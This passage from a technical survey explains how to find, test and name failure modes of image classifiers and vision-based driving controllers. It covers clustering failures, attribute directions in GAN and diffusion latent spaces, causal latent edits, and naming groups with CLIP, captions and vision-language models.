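The comparison with the original classifier is essential because many generated images have bright surroundings. In a version of the experiment with a lower brightness threshold, about 1,000 of 2,000 random "No Passing" images met the criterion. A group of bright failures could therefore appear even if the background made no difference to the classifier. The test was also fairly easy. Speth and colleagues chose brightness because the autoencoder had learned it and because the original classifiers' failures already included groups based on brightness. A fault triggered by a feature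 the autoencoder could not draw would not have appeared.

The method failed on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The autoencoder blurred every image it rebuilt, so Speth and colleagues had no usable tests for a classifier. They expect better generators to solve this problem. Modern generators do produce sharp photographs, but usually from much longer codes, which makes raw latent distance a problem again. A tester would probably have to group the failures by image features instead.

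### Missed causes and surplus groups

Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 ways of grouping failures by image features. They used six networks, including one that predicts a car's steering angle from a dashboard camera. To create failures with known causes, they took images that a network had handled correctly and added blur, darkness, noise, a hand over the driver's face or another disturbance until the network failed. They then clustered these failures together with ordinary ones.

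They scored each result on the purity of its groups and on whether it found the planted causes. A group's purity is the share of its images that have its most common planted cause. A cause counts as found if it accounts for at least 90% of the images in some group. The most successful recipes used features from an image-recognition network without further training. They compressed these features to two numbers per image with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together, and then used DBSCAN to group the images. With VGG-16 as the network, average purity was 94.3%.

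The table compares some of these recipes. "Rare" causes are those behind less than 18% of the failures, which come from a separate experiment with varying numbers of images.

| Features, compression and clustering | Groups | Causes found, of 29 | Groups per cause found | Rare causes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 174 | 28 | 6.2 | 85% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 161 | 29 | 5.6 | 82% |
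| ResNet-50, none, HDBSCAN | 284 | 24 | 11.8 | 66% |
| VGG-16, none, k-means | 19 | 17 | 1.1 | 51% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, k-means | 18 | 15 | 1.2 | 34% |

k-means gives the short list that a reader would like, but it does so by losing causes. It spreads the images of a rare cause over the larger groups, where nobody will notice them. DBSCAN finds nearly everything and splits each cause into about six groups. Attaoui and colleagues consider the surplus acceptable because people can recognise the common feature of a pure group quickly, and in their earlier user study five images were enough. For a taxonomy this seems the right choice, since a person can merge two groups with the same cause but cannot recover a cause that the clustering has hidden. The merging has to come before anyone counts frequencies, because a mode split into six would otherwise look like six small ones.

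None of the recipes did well on causes behind less than 5% of the failures. The planted causes also favour general image features, because blur, noise and darkness change the whole picture, while a painted strip on a runway changes only part of it. Even so, the best recipe split the steering network's failures into 37 groups when only four causes had been planted. All the tests used single images, and none ran the controller in a closed loop.

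Features from an autoencoder, or from heatmaps of what influenced the network, produced less pure groups, with a median purity of 65% compared with 80% for the recognition networks. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder failed to capture the planted disturbances because its training data didn't include them. This problem is smaller in a latent search, because the generator made the failing images and every visible difference between them must come from the code or another input.

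Finding rare modes also requires enough failures. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety*, Mykel Kochenderfer, a co-author of the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, calls for a statistically significant collection of failures to identify the modes correctly. Penguin Random House's description of the book lists falsification, the estimation of failure probabilities, reachability, explainability and runtime monitoring, but does not list clustering as a separate topic.

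Detecting a rare mode can take hundreds of failures. If a mode accounts for 2% of all failures and a clustering program needs at least five examples to form a group, 200 independently drawn failures have about a 37% chance of including enough examples. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 450 failures. Failures from a guided search are not independent, so the real number may be higher.

### Grouping by what happened on the road

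Clustering can also compare whole trajectories instead of single images. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) grouped collisions by their sequence of events. It tested two driving policies on a simulated two-lane highway with one other car, trained to provoke collisions. The simulator is two-dimensional and the policies read positions and speeds directly, so the study used no camera or image generator.

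Before grouping, Humeniuk and colleagues discarded collisions that the other car had forced, for example by cutting in at less than a safe distance. This serves the same purpose as setting aside hopeless starting states. The team also removed near-duplicate collisions by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before the crash.

They then turned each remaining collision into a list of numbers, one per time step. For example, 6 means the other car cuts in ahead, 7 means it brakes in the same lane, 0 means nothing notable happens, and 999 means the cars collide. The list 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999 describes a cut-in followed by braking and a crash. The Levenshtein distance d between two lists is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. In the graph, the link between the two failures has weight 1/(1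 + d). The Leiden algorithm sorted about 200 distinct failures per policy into about 12 groups.

Humeniuk and colleagues preferred Leiden to DBSCAN and HDBSCAN because it has few settings and leaves no outliers for a person to inspect. However, leaving no outliers also means that a one-off failure is hidden inside a larger group. The researchers chose the number of neighbours using about 100 scenarios that they had already sorted into seven groups. For a new kind of controller, someone would have to do this sorting first, and testing on seven known groups cannot show whether the method would detect an eighth.

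Oddly, the distance can also count a delayed cut-in as a bigger difference than a missing one. If the car in front had been in the same lane all along, the 6 in the example would become a 0, and the distance would be 1. If the same cut-in happened after two more uneventful steps, the distance would be 2. Merging runs of identical events before the comparison would reduce this effect but lose some information about timing.

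Humeniuk and colleagues watched the recordings and described fewer failure patterns than there were groups, so some of the 12 groups probably belong to the same mode. The policies changed lane into a neighbouring car, failed to brake behind a slowing one, merged with too little room, or followed the other car's lane change too closely. Only the second policy moved away from the other car and then changed lane into it.

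Event sequences show what the vehicle did but not why its camera-based controller misread the scene. A tester could first group failures by their event sequences, then split each group by the images from the period before the failure became unavoidable.

### Why a dense group may mean nothing

All these methods cluster the failures without using the codes that passed. A dense group may therefore mark a region where the controller fails unusually often, a region that the search sampled often, or a kind of scene that the generator produces often.

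The parameter study by Speth and colleagues includes an extreme case in which the search itself created dense groups of failures. In one setting, every search started from the code with all 16 numbers at zero, and 65.12% of 8,600 tests failed, which is exactly the share expected if every test failed for 28 of the 43 kinds of sign. The search involves no further randomness, so all 200 tests for a sign must have ended at the same code, and the 5,600 failures were 28 codes repeated 200 times. Without deduplication, a clustering program would find 28 perfectly dense groups. The range of starting codes also strongly affects the failure rate. Without any search, 2% of random codes failed when their numbers lay between −0.5 and 0.5, but 33% failed when the range was −2 to 2.

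The generator's mix of scenes can also produce misleading groups of failures. Suppose that 40% of its scenes are at night and that the controller fails in 5% of scenes both by day and by night. Then 40% of the failures are at night. Any embedding that separates day from night will divide the failures into two clean groups, even though darkness doesn't affect how often the controller fails. The passing scenes would divide in the same way.

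Clustering the passing codes from the log as well would reveal some false groups, but the search biased those codes too, so collecting new data is safer.

### Drawing fresh codes from a group

The tester draws 100 new codes from the part of latent space that the group occupies and runs the controller on each. The group's original members cannot serve for this, because they are in the group only because they failed. Suppose 72 of the 100 new codes fail. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

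[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.72, n = 100 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.80. The ten images per group in *Defuse* give a much less precise estimate. If six of the ten fail, the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.83, and a group with a true failure rate of 60% would fall short of the "more than half" threshold 37% of the time.

The tester then needs the base rate, the failure rate of codes drawn from the generator's usual distribution. If 78 of 1,000 such codes fail, the interval is 0.06 to 0.10, and the group is clearly a region of elevated failure. If 70% of them fail, the group's 72% failure rate is close to the base rate and doesn't set the group apart.

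In a closed loop, the base rate has to be measured from the same starting states as the group. Otherwise, if the aircraft in a group all started near the runway's edge, their images would seem to cause the failures. The tester can run the group's starting states once with fresh codes from the group and once with ordinary random codes, then compare the two failure rates. If the rates are about equal, the starting states account for the failures.

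The method of drawing codes also affects the result. A tester can sample directly from a Gaussian mixture, but narrowing the distribution, as Slack and colleagues did, would test only its core and could give a misleadingly good rate. HDBSCAN and Leiden provide no distribution to sample from, but a tester can add small random changes to members of the group. This follows the group's shape better than sampling around its centre, which may lie outside the group if it is curved. For groups formed in an embedding, the tester can draw codes from the whole latent space, render each one and keep those whose images fall inside the group. This takes many images but avoids most of the closed-loop runs.

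With 12 groups, the test requires 1,200 runs. If each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate and the groups are independent, the chance that at least one misses is 46%. Wider intervals or a second batch of codes for the borderline groups would reduce that risk.

Failures that HDBSCAN leaves as noise should get a smaller version of the same test. The tester can make 20 slightly changed copies of an isolated failure code and run them from the same starting state. If several fail, the code may be the only known example of a rare mode, and a local search around it can find more examples. If none fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate still extends to 16%, so the original failure should stay on the list as a single case.

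## Linking failure groups to attributes such as time of day or occlusion

If a group passes the fresh-code test, the controller fails unusually often in that part of latent space. The tester still has to find out what the group's scenes have in common. Looking at the images may be enough if they are all plainly dark, but subtler or combined conditions are easy to misjudge by eye. The tester can measure such conditions using attribute directions, which are directions in latent space along which one visible property changes, such as darkness or how much of a pedestrian a parked van hides.

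### Finding the direction of an attribute

The usual method comes from work on faces. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, drew 500,000 random codes of 512 numbers and generated an image from each. A separately trained network scored every image for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 images with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two sets of points, to 70% of these codes. In 512 dimensions this boundary is a hyperplane, and the attribute direction is its unit normal n, the vector of length 1 at right angles to it. To edit an image, they moved its code along the normal:

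z′ = z + αn

In InterFaceGAN, a method by Shen and colleagues, a positive α adds the attribute and a negative one removes it. With a road generator, the tester would label scenes as day or night instead.

The hyperplanes correctly classified 95.6% to 100% of the clear cases left out of the fit. Accuracy fell to between 75% and 90% on 480,000 random codes, probably because many ordinary images are borderline, as a road at dusk would be. Nearly all random codes lie within 5 units of any hyperplane through the origin, and edits beyond that distance no longer showed the same person. A tester should therefore limit α, or the edited scene may be one the generator would almost never produce.

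Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 badly drawn faces by hand and found a direction for image quality in the same way. If a failure group lies far towards the "bad" end of such a direction, its failures may be due to the generator rather than the controller.

A support vector machine returns a boundary even for an attribute that the generator cannot change. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, therefore added a check. They moved K codes 2 units along each normal and scored the images again:

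Δs = (1/K) Σ max(F(G(z + 2n)) − F(G(z)), 0)

where G is the generator and F is the classifier's score for the attribute. If Δs is close to zero, the direction does not control the attribute. The formula counts decreases as zero, so a direction that darkens half the scenes and brightens the rest would still get a good score. Averaging the signed changes avoids this.

Their generators produced images of rooms, bridges, churches and towers, which are closer to road scenes than portraits are. The early layers set the layout, the middle layers the objects, and the late layers the lighting and colours. A tester who wants to darken a road without moving the lane lines could try changing only the late layers.

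### Single channels and directions without labels

Other methods find directions without labels. One applies principal component analysis to many random codes and takes the directions in which they vary most. Another computes directions from the generator's weights. In both cases, a person must look at edited images to learn what each direction does.

Wu and colleagues, who measured how cleanly StyleGAN's latent spaces separate attributes, looked for single channels of the style space S instead. Their method needs only 10 to 30 examples of an attribute. For each channel, they express the examples' values as deviations from the average over all images, in standard deviations, and compute

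θ = |mean deviation| / standard deviation of the deviations

A high θ means that the examples differ from the average image in the same way. Of 26 facial attributes, 16 had at least one channel that controlled them, and the other 10, such as "young" and "chubby", had none. Broad conditions such as "bad weather" may well have no such channel either, since they involve the sky, the road surface and visibility together.

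Occlusion affects one part of the picture, so it calls for a latent direction that changes only that part. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, find such directions with a mask. In a driving scene, the mask could cover a pedestrian whom a van may hide. Let J₀ be the generator's Jacobian for the pixels inside the mask, and J₁ the Jacobian for those outside. The eigenvectors of J₀ᵀJ₀ with large eigenvalues change the inside, and the eigenvectors of J₁ᵀJ₁ with eigenvalues near zero barely change the outside. Li and colleagues use the directions that belong to both sets. Their edits still sometimes changed other areas, mostly when they altered shapes such as the outline of the face.

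### Directions in diffusion models

A diffusion model has no single short code like a GAN's. The starting noise determines the image if sampling adds no further noise, but attributes are hard to find in that noise. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) used the "h-space" that Kwon and colleagues proposed, which is the activations in the narrowest layer of the denoising network at every denoising step. In their face model, these activations are 32,768 numbers per step.

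Their labelled method is simpler than a support vector machine. They take n pairs of images with and without an attribute and average the differences between their activations:

v = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ⁺ − qᵢ⁻)

Finding a stable direction for "smile" took a few examples in h-space but more than 200 in the starting noise. A tester who has searched the noise can therefore record each failing scene's h-space activations and look for attributes there. However, h-space does not determine the whole image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two faces, features such as gender changed places but the backgrounds stayed. Unlabelled directions were also harder to interpret for churches and bedrooms than for aligned faces.

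Newer methods work on other kinds of network. *SliderEdit++* (2026) describes several, including Concept Sliders, which train a small add-on to the model's weights for each attribute, and FluxSpace, which finds directions inside flow-matching transformers. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) computes directions from the model's attention weights without further training. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) trains a network to translate changes in StyleGAN's channels into changes in h-space.

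If a driving model accepts text, the tester can keep the noise fixed and change "day" to "night" in the prompt. This is convenient but gives less control. *GeoNaviDiff* warns that coarse conditions can cause unintended changes, and *SCALEX* (2025) notes that directions in the text embedding mainly reflect associations in language.

### Attributes that change together

The dot product of two attribute directions predicts how strongly the attributes are correlated in the generated images. If the score for attribute i is roughly λᵢnᵢᵀz, and z follows a standard normal distribution, two scores have covariance λᵢλⱼnᵢᵀnⱼ and correlation nᵢᵀnⱼ. Shen and colleagues found a dot product of 0.52 between gender and eyeglasses, and a correlation of 0.47 in the images. For age and gender, the figures were 0.49 and 0.42. The researchers suggest that the generator learned these links from its training photographs,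 in which older men wear glasses more often. A generator of road images could link night with headlights in the same way.

To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, Shen and colleagues subtract the shared part:

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

This projected direction is perpendicular to n₂, so moving along it leaves the score n₂ᵀz unchanged. To keep several attributes' scores unchanged, the tester subtracts the projection onto the subspace spanned by their directions.

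The correction depends on accurate directions. In StyleGAN's W space, Shen and colleagues found an age direction that also added glasses, although it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction. The projection therefore subtracted almost nothing, and the age direction still added glasses.

Haas and colleagues measured the effect of projection with CLIP scores. Without projection, editing a face towards "glasses" changed the glasses score by 0.32, but also changed the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66. With projection, the changes were 0.38 for glasses, 0.13 for age and 0.07 for gender. However, the change in the score for wearing a hat rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as much as the change for glasses. Projection helps, but the tester still has to score the edited images to find any unwanted changes that remain. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) replaces fixed directions with a trained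 editing network because of this entanglement.

### How much of a failure direction has a name

The tester can treat failure as one more attribute by fitting a hyperplane between a group's failing codes and passing codes from the same starting states. The hyperplane's unit normal f points towards failure. Each group needs its own fit, because a controller that fails in both glare and darkness has failures on both sides of the passing codes, and the two directions would largely cancel in a joint fit. The same approach works on CLIP embeddings, where words can help name the groups. When the attributes are simulator parameters, the tester can use rules for a similar purpose.

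Suppose the unit normals for night, n, and wet road, w, have a dot product of 0.6, and f has dot products of 0.7 with n and 0.6 with w. Two random unit vectors in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.04 in size, so both attributes seem important. To allow for their overlap, the tester looks for the combination an + bw that is closest to f. Least squares gives two equations:

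a + 0.6b = 0.7
0.6a + b = 0.6

The solution is a = 0.34/0.64 ≈ 0.53 and b = 0.18/0.64 ≈ 0.28. The combination explains 0.7a + 0.6b ≈ 0.54 of the squared length of f, leaving 46% unexplained.

Night alone would explain 0.7² = 49%, so adding wet road contributes only 5 percentage points. If wet road were entered first, it would explain 36%, and night would then add 18 points. The part that both attributes explain can't be assigned uniquely to either one, so a statement such as "49% of this failure is due to night" would be misleading.

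The unnamed 46% may be a missing attribute or just noise. The average of N independent codes in d dimensions has a squared error of about d/N, which is 0.85 for 600 failures in 512 dimensions. If f is the difference between the average failing code and the average passing code, the true difference has length 1, and passing codes are plentiful, this error makes up 0.85/1.85, or 46%, of the total squared length. Sampling error could therefore explain the whole unnamed part. With 5,000 failures, it would account for about 9% of the squared length.

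Splitting the failures into two halves helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the remainder, f − 0.53n − 0.28w, points in a similar direction in both halves, the tester can move some latent codes along it and see what changes in the images. Otherwise, the tester needs more failures before trying to name the direction.

Li and colleagues faced a similar limit when they explained face classifiers. They kept only the part of the classifier's gradient that lay in named subspaces, such as eye shape or lip colour, and moved latent codes along it. This gave readable explanations, such as that one classifier rated faces with bigger eyes and redder lips as more attractive. But they note that the named subspaces cover only a very small portion of the latent space, and that how the rest affects the classifier remains unknown.

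### Ranking channels by their effect on a classifier

The tester can also start from the system under test and find the latent dimensions that affect it most. Le Coz and colleagues did this with a classifier of handwritten digits. They left half of the training images clean and added blur and then noise to the other half. They trained a StyleGAN2 and the classifier on this mixture, and the classifier reached 97% accuracy. For many generated digits, they computed how fast the classifier's score for the correct digit changed with each channel of S, then ranked the channels by their average rate.

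Next they took an average digit and moved one channel at a time in the harmful direction. Of the ten most influential channels, three seemed to add noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. Nobody had added deformation or occlusion to the training images, so the method found weaknesses beyond those introduced on purpose. None of the ten mainly added blur, although every corrupted training image was blurred. Blur may have mattered less to this classifier, or the generator may have linked it with noise because the two always occurred together.

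In two-dimensional maps of the codes, S separated errors from correct answers better than W or Z did. The values of the top three channels in S also had visibly different distributions for errors and correct answers, while three randomly chosen channels showed no difference.

Le Coz and colleagues increased each change until the classifier's confidence in the original digit fell to 50%. By then, some of the 3s had turned into an 8, a 1 or a 5, and the classifier was right to change its answer for those. Similarly, if changing a channel moves the lane, the correct steering command changes too. Averaging a channel's effect across scenes can also hide the harm it does, because a channel that does harm when raised in some scenes and when lowered in others can average out to nearly zero. It is therefore better to rank channels within one failure group.

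### Detect: deciding whether a change should matter

Chen and colleagues address the problem of changed answers with Detect, a tool that separates changes that should affect the answer from those that should not. Most of their experiments test classifiers that decide whether a person in a portrait is wearing glasses.

Detect generates a random portrait with StyleGAN2 and computes how sensitive the classifier's raw score is to each of the 9,088 channels in S. The preferred method, SmoothGrad, averages ten gradients, each computed with a little noise added to the code. It took about 6 seconds per portrait. Testing each channel separately took 140 seconds and found channels with much less influence, but it doesn't require access to the classifier's gradients. Detect keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each early or middle layer and the 5 most sensitive in each fine layer.

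It then changes these channels one at a time, by a fixed step in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence. A channel counts as influential if the raw score falls by more than 40%. This threshold detects sensitivity, so the classifier may still give the right answer after such a drop.

Detect then gives a VLM the original portrait, the changed one and an image that marks the differences. The VLM is instructed to judge only whether glasses have appeared or disappeared, ignoring changes in lighting or colour. Detect takes the majority answer across several portraits per channel. A channel is relevant if it adds or removes glasses, and an influential channel is spurious if it changes only something else, such as the eyebrows. For each relevant channel, Detect searches for the smallest change that flips the classifier's prediction, and the VLM labels the resulting image.

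To check the VLMs, Chen and colleagues collected answers to 1,069 questions from 69 people and discarded 22 submissions that failed attention checks. Judging relevance was harder than labelling. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and OpenAI's o4-mini matched people's answers most often, and Chen and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for its balance of accuracy, cost and speed. On labelling, all but one of the models matched people's answers nearly as well as people matched each other's. But the questions were simple, such as whether a face has glasses, which is easier to see than whether a shadow should change a steering command.

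Detect found a clear difference between two classifiers with similar accuracy. One was a ResNet50, a convolutional network trained in full on the task, and the other was SWAG, a vision transformer with a fixed pretrained body and a small trained head. The relevance ratio is the share of influential channels that are relevant.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
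| Relevant and spurious channels | 68 and 36 | 39 and 56 |
| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Relevant and spurious test images | 329 and 86 | 55 and 113 |

SWAG's spurious channels mostly changed the width of the face, the lighting or the exposure, while those of ResNet50 changed details such as eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames.

The ratios are approximate. The channels in the table add up to 104 for ResNet50 and 95 for SWAG, but Chen and colleagues list only 94 and 60 distinct channels, so some must count as both relevant and spurious, including at least 35 for SWAG. The same channel apparently adds glasses to one face and changes something else on another. Counting test images instead gives ratios of 0.79 and 0.33, so the difference between the classifiers does not depend on this double counting.

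Chen and colleagues also compared Detect with SpRAy, an older method that makes a heatmap of the pixels behind each decision and clusters the heatmaps. SpRAy suggested nine clusters, but a map of the data showed mostly one continuous cloud, and many heatmaps highlighted the area around the glasses. A heatmap cannot distinguish a classifier that responds to glasses from one that relies on the style of the frame, because both use the same pixels, but changing the frame style can. The experiment shows that Detect's results are easier to interpret, but because it had no planted fault, it does not show how many of the true weaknesses either method found.

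To repair the ResNet50, they retrained its last layer on a mixture of 80% original and 20% generated images. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 99.7%, and accuracy on generated images near the decision boundary rose from 93.5% to 100%. The generated test images came from the same generator as the generated training images, and the same VLM labelled both, so the result does not show that the classifier improved on difficult real photographs.

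Detect also tested a car detector, which is closer to driving. The spurious channels for this detector changed colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint. But Detect's single-channel changes produced images further from the decision boundary than those from Mimicry, which mixes whole latent codes. Chen and colleagues think the detector is robust enough to require broader changes. If driving controllers are similar, testers may have to change several channels together.

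To use the method on a failure group, the tester would start from the group's codes and replace the classifier's score with the steering error at the moment the failure began. The tester would ask the VLM whether the change should alter the correct command.

### From correlation to cause

A high dot product between failure and night shows only that the failures tend to occur at night. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) shows how such a link can mislead. In photographs of members of parliament, gender classifiers had made the most errors on dark-skinned women. But few men in these photographs had long hair and almost no light-skinned women had short hair, so the effects of skin colour and hair length were hard to separate.

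Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2 to generate grids of matched faces, with skin tone changing along one side and hair length along the other. The errors on these faces depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, whereas the comparison of photographs had linked them to gender and skin tone. Adding more photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data might therefore have done little to fix the actual weakness.

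The tester can run the same kind of experiment in a closed loop. The tester takes a failing scene, keeps the starting state, and moves the latent code along one attribute direction, for example from night towards day. The controller then repeats the run from the start. If the search used a new code at every step, the tester adds the same shift to each code in the original series. The later images will also differ because the vehicle takes a different path, which is part of the effect being measured. If the vehicle now stays within its specification, the edit has removed the failure.

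One rescued run is weak evidence, because almost any change may remove a marginal failure. The tester therefore also makes control edits that change the image by a similar amount along unrelated directions. If a daylight edit rescues 48 of 60 failing runs and the control edits rescue 15, about a quarter of the failures were fragile, and daylight has an effect well beyond that. As a second check, the tester darkens passing scenes from the same starting states and counts how many begin to fail.

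Naming a failure group after an attribute can mislead even when the attribute does affect the controller. Chakraborty and Bansal's taxiing aircraft followed the painted strip by day but not at night, but daylight mattered only because it made the strip visible. After finding an attribute that matters, the tester should check whether changing only part of what it alters in the image has the same effect.

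### How entanglement can mislead the test

In the earlier example, the directions for night and wet road had a dot product of 0.6. Moving a code 2 units from night towards day therefore lowers its night score by 2 and its wet-road score by 1.2. If reflections on the wet road caused the failure, the edit may remove the failure by drying the road, and the tester would wrongly blame the dark.

The projected direction, n − 0.6w, has length 0.8. Rescaled to length 1, it changes the night score by 0.8 per unit and leaves the wet-road score unchanged. Lowering the night score by 2 therefore takes a step of 2.5 units. A tester who keeps the old step of 2 makes a weaker edit that leaves the scene fairly dark, and may conclude for that reason alone that darkness is harmless.

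Testing every combination of the two attributes separates their effects more clearly. If the failing scenes show a wet road at night, the tester turns each one into a wet road by day, a dry road at night and a dry road by day, and runs every version from the same starting state. If 90 of 100 failures remain on the wet road by day but only 15 remain on the dry road at night, the water is the main cause. If most failures disappear when either condition alone is changed, the failure mode needs both conditions, and its name should mention both.

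This works only if the images match their labels. Projection can remove only attributes whose directions are known, so the daylight edit may still switch off headlights or reduce the traffic. The generator may also draw dry roads at night badly if they were rare in its training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues had people label the edited faces because even their corrected directions sometimes changed other attributes. People or a VLM can do the same for road scenes, recording every visible difference as well as the intended one.

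If the daylight edit also moves the centreline in the image, the controller may avoid the failure for that reason alone. The tester should therefore run a state estimator on every edited scene and discard scenes whose estimated state no longer matches the state given to the generator.

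## Naming failure groups with captions and vision-language models

An attribute test needs a candidate cause, such as darkness or a wet road, which so far a person has had to propose. Models that connect images with text can suggest candidates from the group's scenes, and the candidate that passes the test becomes the failure mode's name. A tester can caption every scene in the group and summarise the captions, find the phrase whose embedding is closest to the group, or show a vision-language model the failures beside comparable successes and ask what differs. The images should come from before the failure became unavoidable, because images of the crash itself mostly produce the name "crash" rather than a cause.

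### The nearest phrase

The first method to both find groups of classifier errors and describe them in words was *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). It uses CLIP embeddings, in which a phrase can name a group if it lies close to the group's images. But the average embedding of a group mostly reflects what every image of its class has in common. For a group of misclassified birds, the nearest phrase would probably be "bird". Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore subtract the class average and pick the phrase with the highest value of

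tᵀ(g − c)

where t is the phrase's embedding, g is the average embedding of the group, and c is the average for the most common class in it. A controller has no classes, but a tester could subtract the average over successful scenes from the same starting states.

To measure how well Domino works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. In each case a classifier was weak on a known subgroup, because the subgroup was rare in training, often had wrong labels, or lacked a feature that usually accompanied its class. On the photographs, Domino ranked the subgroup's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that such tools can give a false sense of security, since a model may be failing on groups that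 the tool never finds.

### Naming the boundary instead of the group

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, consider the average of a group only a proxy for what makes its members fail, so they instead name the boundary between errors and correct answers. They find this boundary for each class by fitting a linear support vector machine to the CLIP embeddings of validation images. The unit normal w of its hyperplane points towards the correct answers.

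Captions have embeddings in the same space, so the hyperplane can score them too. Each class has a reference caption r, such as "a photo of a person", and a list of more specific candidates c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". The score of a candidate is

s(c) = wᵀ(c − r) / ‖c − r‖

and the caption with the most negative score describes the hardest images. The subtraction is necessary because the two captions share most of their words and therefore most of their embedding. What remains after it is roughly the moustache.

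In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones, using photographs chosen so that most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as errors, and the best-scoring captions reflected gender. In another experiment, each of 20 broad classes of small photographs contained five subclasses, one of which was scarce in training, such as beavers among "aquatic mammals". Out of five candidate captions per class, the one for the scarce subclass came first for 80% of the broad classes and in the top two for 95%, compared with 20% and 40% for guessing. Choosing among five captions, one of them known to be right, is far easier than choosing among thousands, which may explain why these results look much better than Domino's.

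The method also indicates whether the errors in a group have a shared feature to name. If the support vector machine cannot separate unseen errors from unseen correct answers, no single direction in CLIP space describes the errors. In tests with faces, the classifier's accuracy on unseen images was higher when Jain and colleagues had planted a stronger correlation.

Both methods choose from a list of candidate captions, so they cannot identify a cause that nobody listed. Some diffusion models can turn a CLIP embedding directly into an image, and Jain and colleagues use this to picture the failure direction without candidate captions, though a person then has to describe the picture. CLIP's weakness with spatial relations is harder to avoid, and it makes "van hiding the lane line" a poor candidate caption even though "van" is a fair one.

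### Captions and collages

A captioning model does not need a candidate list. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) describes a method that captions the misclassified images, extracts keywords that could explain the errors, and validates them with a separate scoring model. The name can only contain what the captions mentioned. *CaptionQA* (2025) measured how much information captions lose by having models answer questions about an image from its caption alone. Accuracy was 9 to 16 percentage points lower than with the image when strong proprietary models wrote the captions, and up to 32 points lower when open models did. GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly when it saw the image, so the questions were easy and the captions had left out the answers. A caption that describes a runway, grass and a clear sky may omit the painted strip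 that misled Chakraborty and Bansal's taxiing aircraft.

A VLM can also take several images as input at once. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) grouped the test images of a dog-breed classifier, put ten images from each group into a collage, and had GPT-5 mini describe what they shared in five words, the most important first. They then checked the leading words by hand for eight of the nine groups, and each word applied to 79% to 100% of its group's images.

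These are good figures, but a word can be true of a group without setting it apart. "Centered" appears in the descriptions of five of the nine groups. The problem was worse on images of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine, where two groups received almost the same name:

| Description | Images | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting | 57 | 44% |
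| angle, lighting, color, background, occlusion | 34 | 82% |

The two groups' names share four of their five words, although the classifier failed on more than half of one group and on fewer than a fifth of the other. Nearly all the images in the group with the higher failure rate came from one low-quality video. Alblas and colleagues call the low quality obvious, but the name leaves it out. They attribute the overlap between the names partly to the data, since images from a few videos have monotonous surroundings. Failures found by a local search of the latent space may be just as similar to one another.

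Another test used dog pictures corrupted with snow, rain, motion blur or black bars. The descriptions mostly matched the corruption, but the description of one group of blurred and partly blacked-out pictures also included the word "indoor", which was not consistently true of them.

### Failures beside successes

All of these collages came from a single group, so GPT-5 mini could not check which of their common features were also common elsewhere. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, a method that compares two sets of images and looks for descriptions that are true more often of one than of the other. VisDiff draws 20 images from each set, captions them, and has a language model propose ten differences. After three rounds of this, CLIP scores each proposal against every image in both sets. VisDiff ranks the proposals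 by how well these scores separate the sets and drops those whose difference is not statistically significant.

On pairs of image sets with a known difference, VisDiff's top proposal was right for 88% of easy pairs (such as dogs and cats in a park), 75% of medium pairs and 61% of hard pairs (such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the same mountains). Showing GPT-4V a grid of the images instead of captions raised accuracy to 95% on easy pairs but lowered it to 57% on hard ones. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that the grid loses visual detail. *ImageSet2Text* (2025), which describes each set with a graph instead of captioning each image, gave better differences than VisDiff in five of six comparisons.

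Real failure groups are never as pure as these test sets. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the two sets of each hard pair, the accuracy of the top proposal fell from 63% to 49%, a modest loss for sets with so many wrong images.

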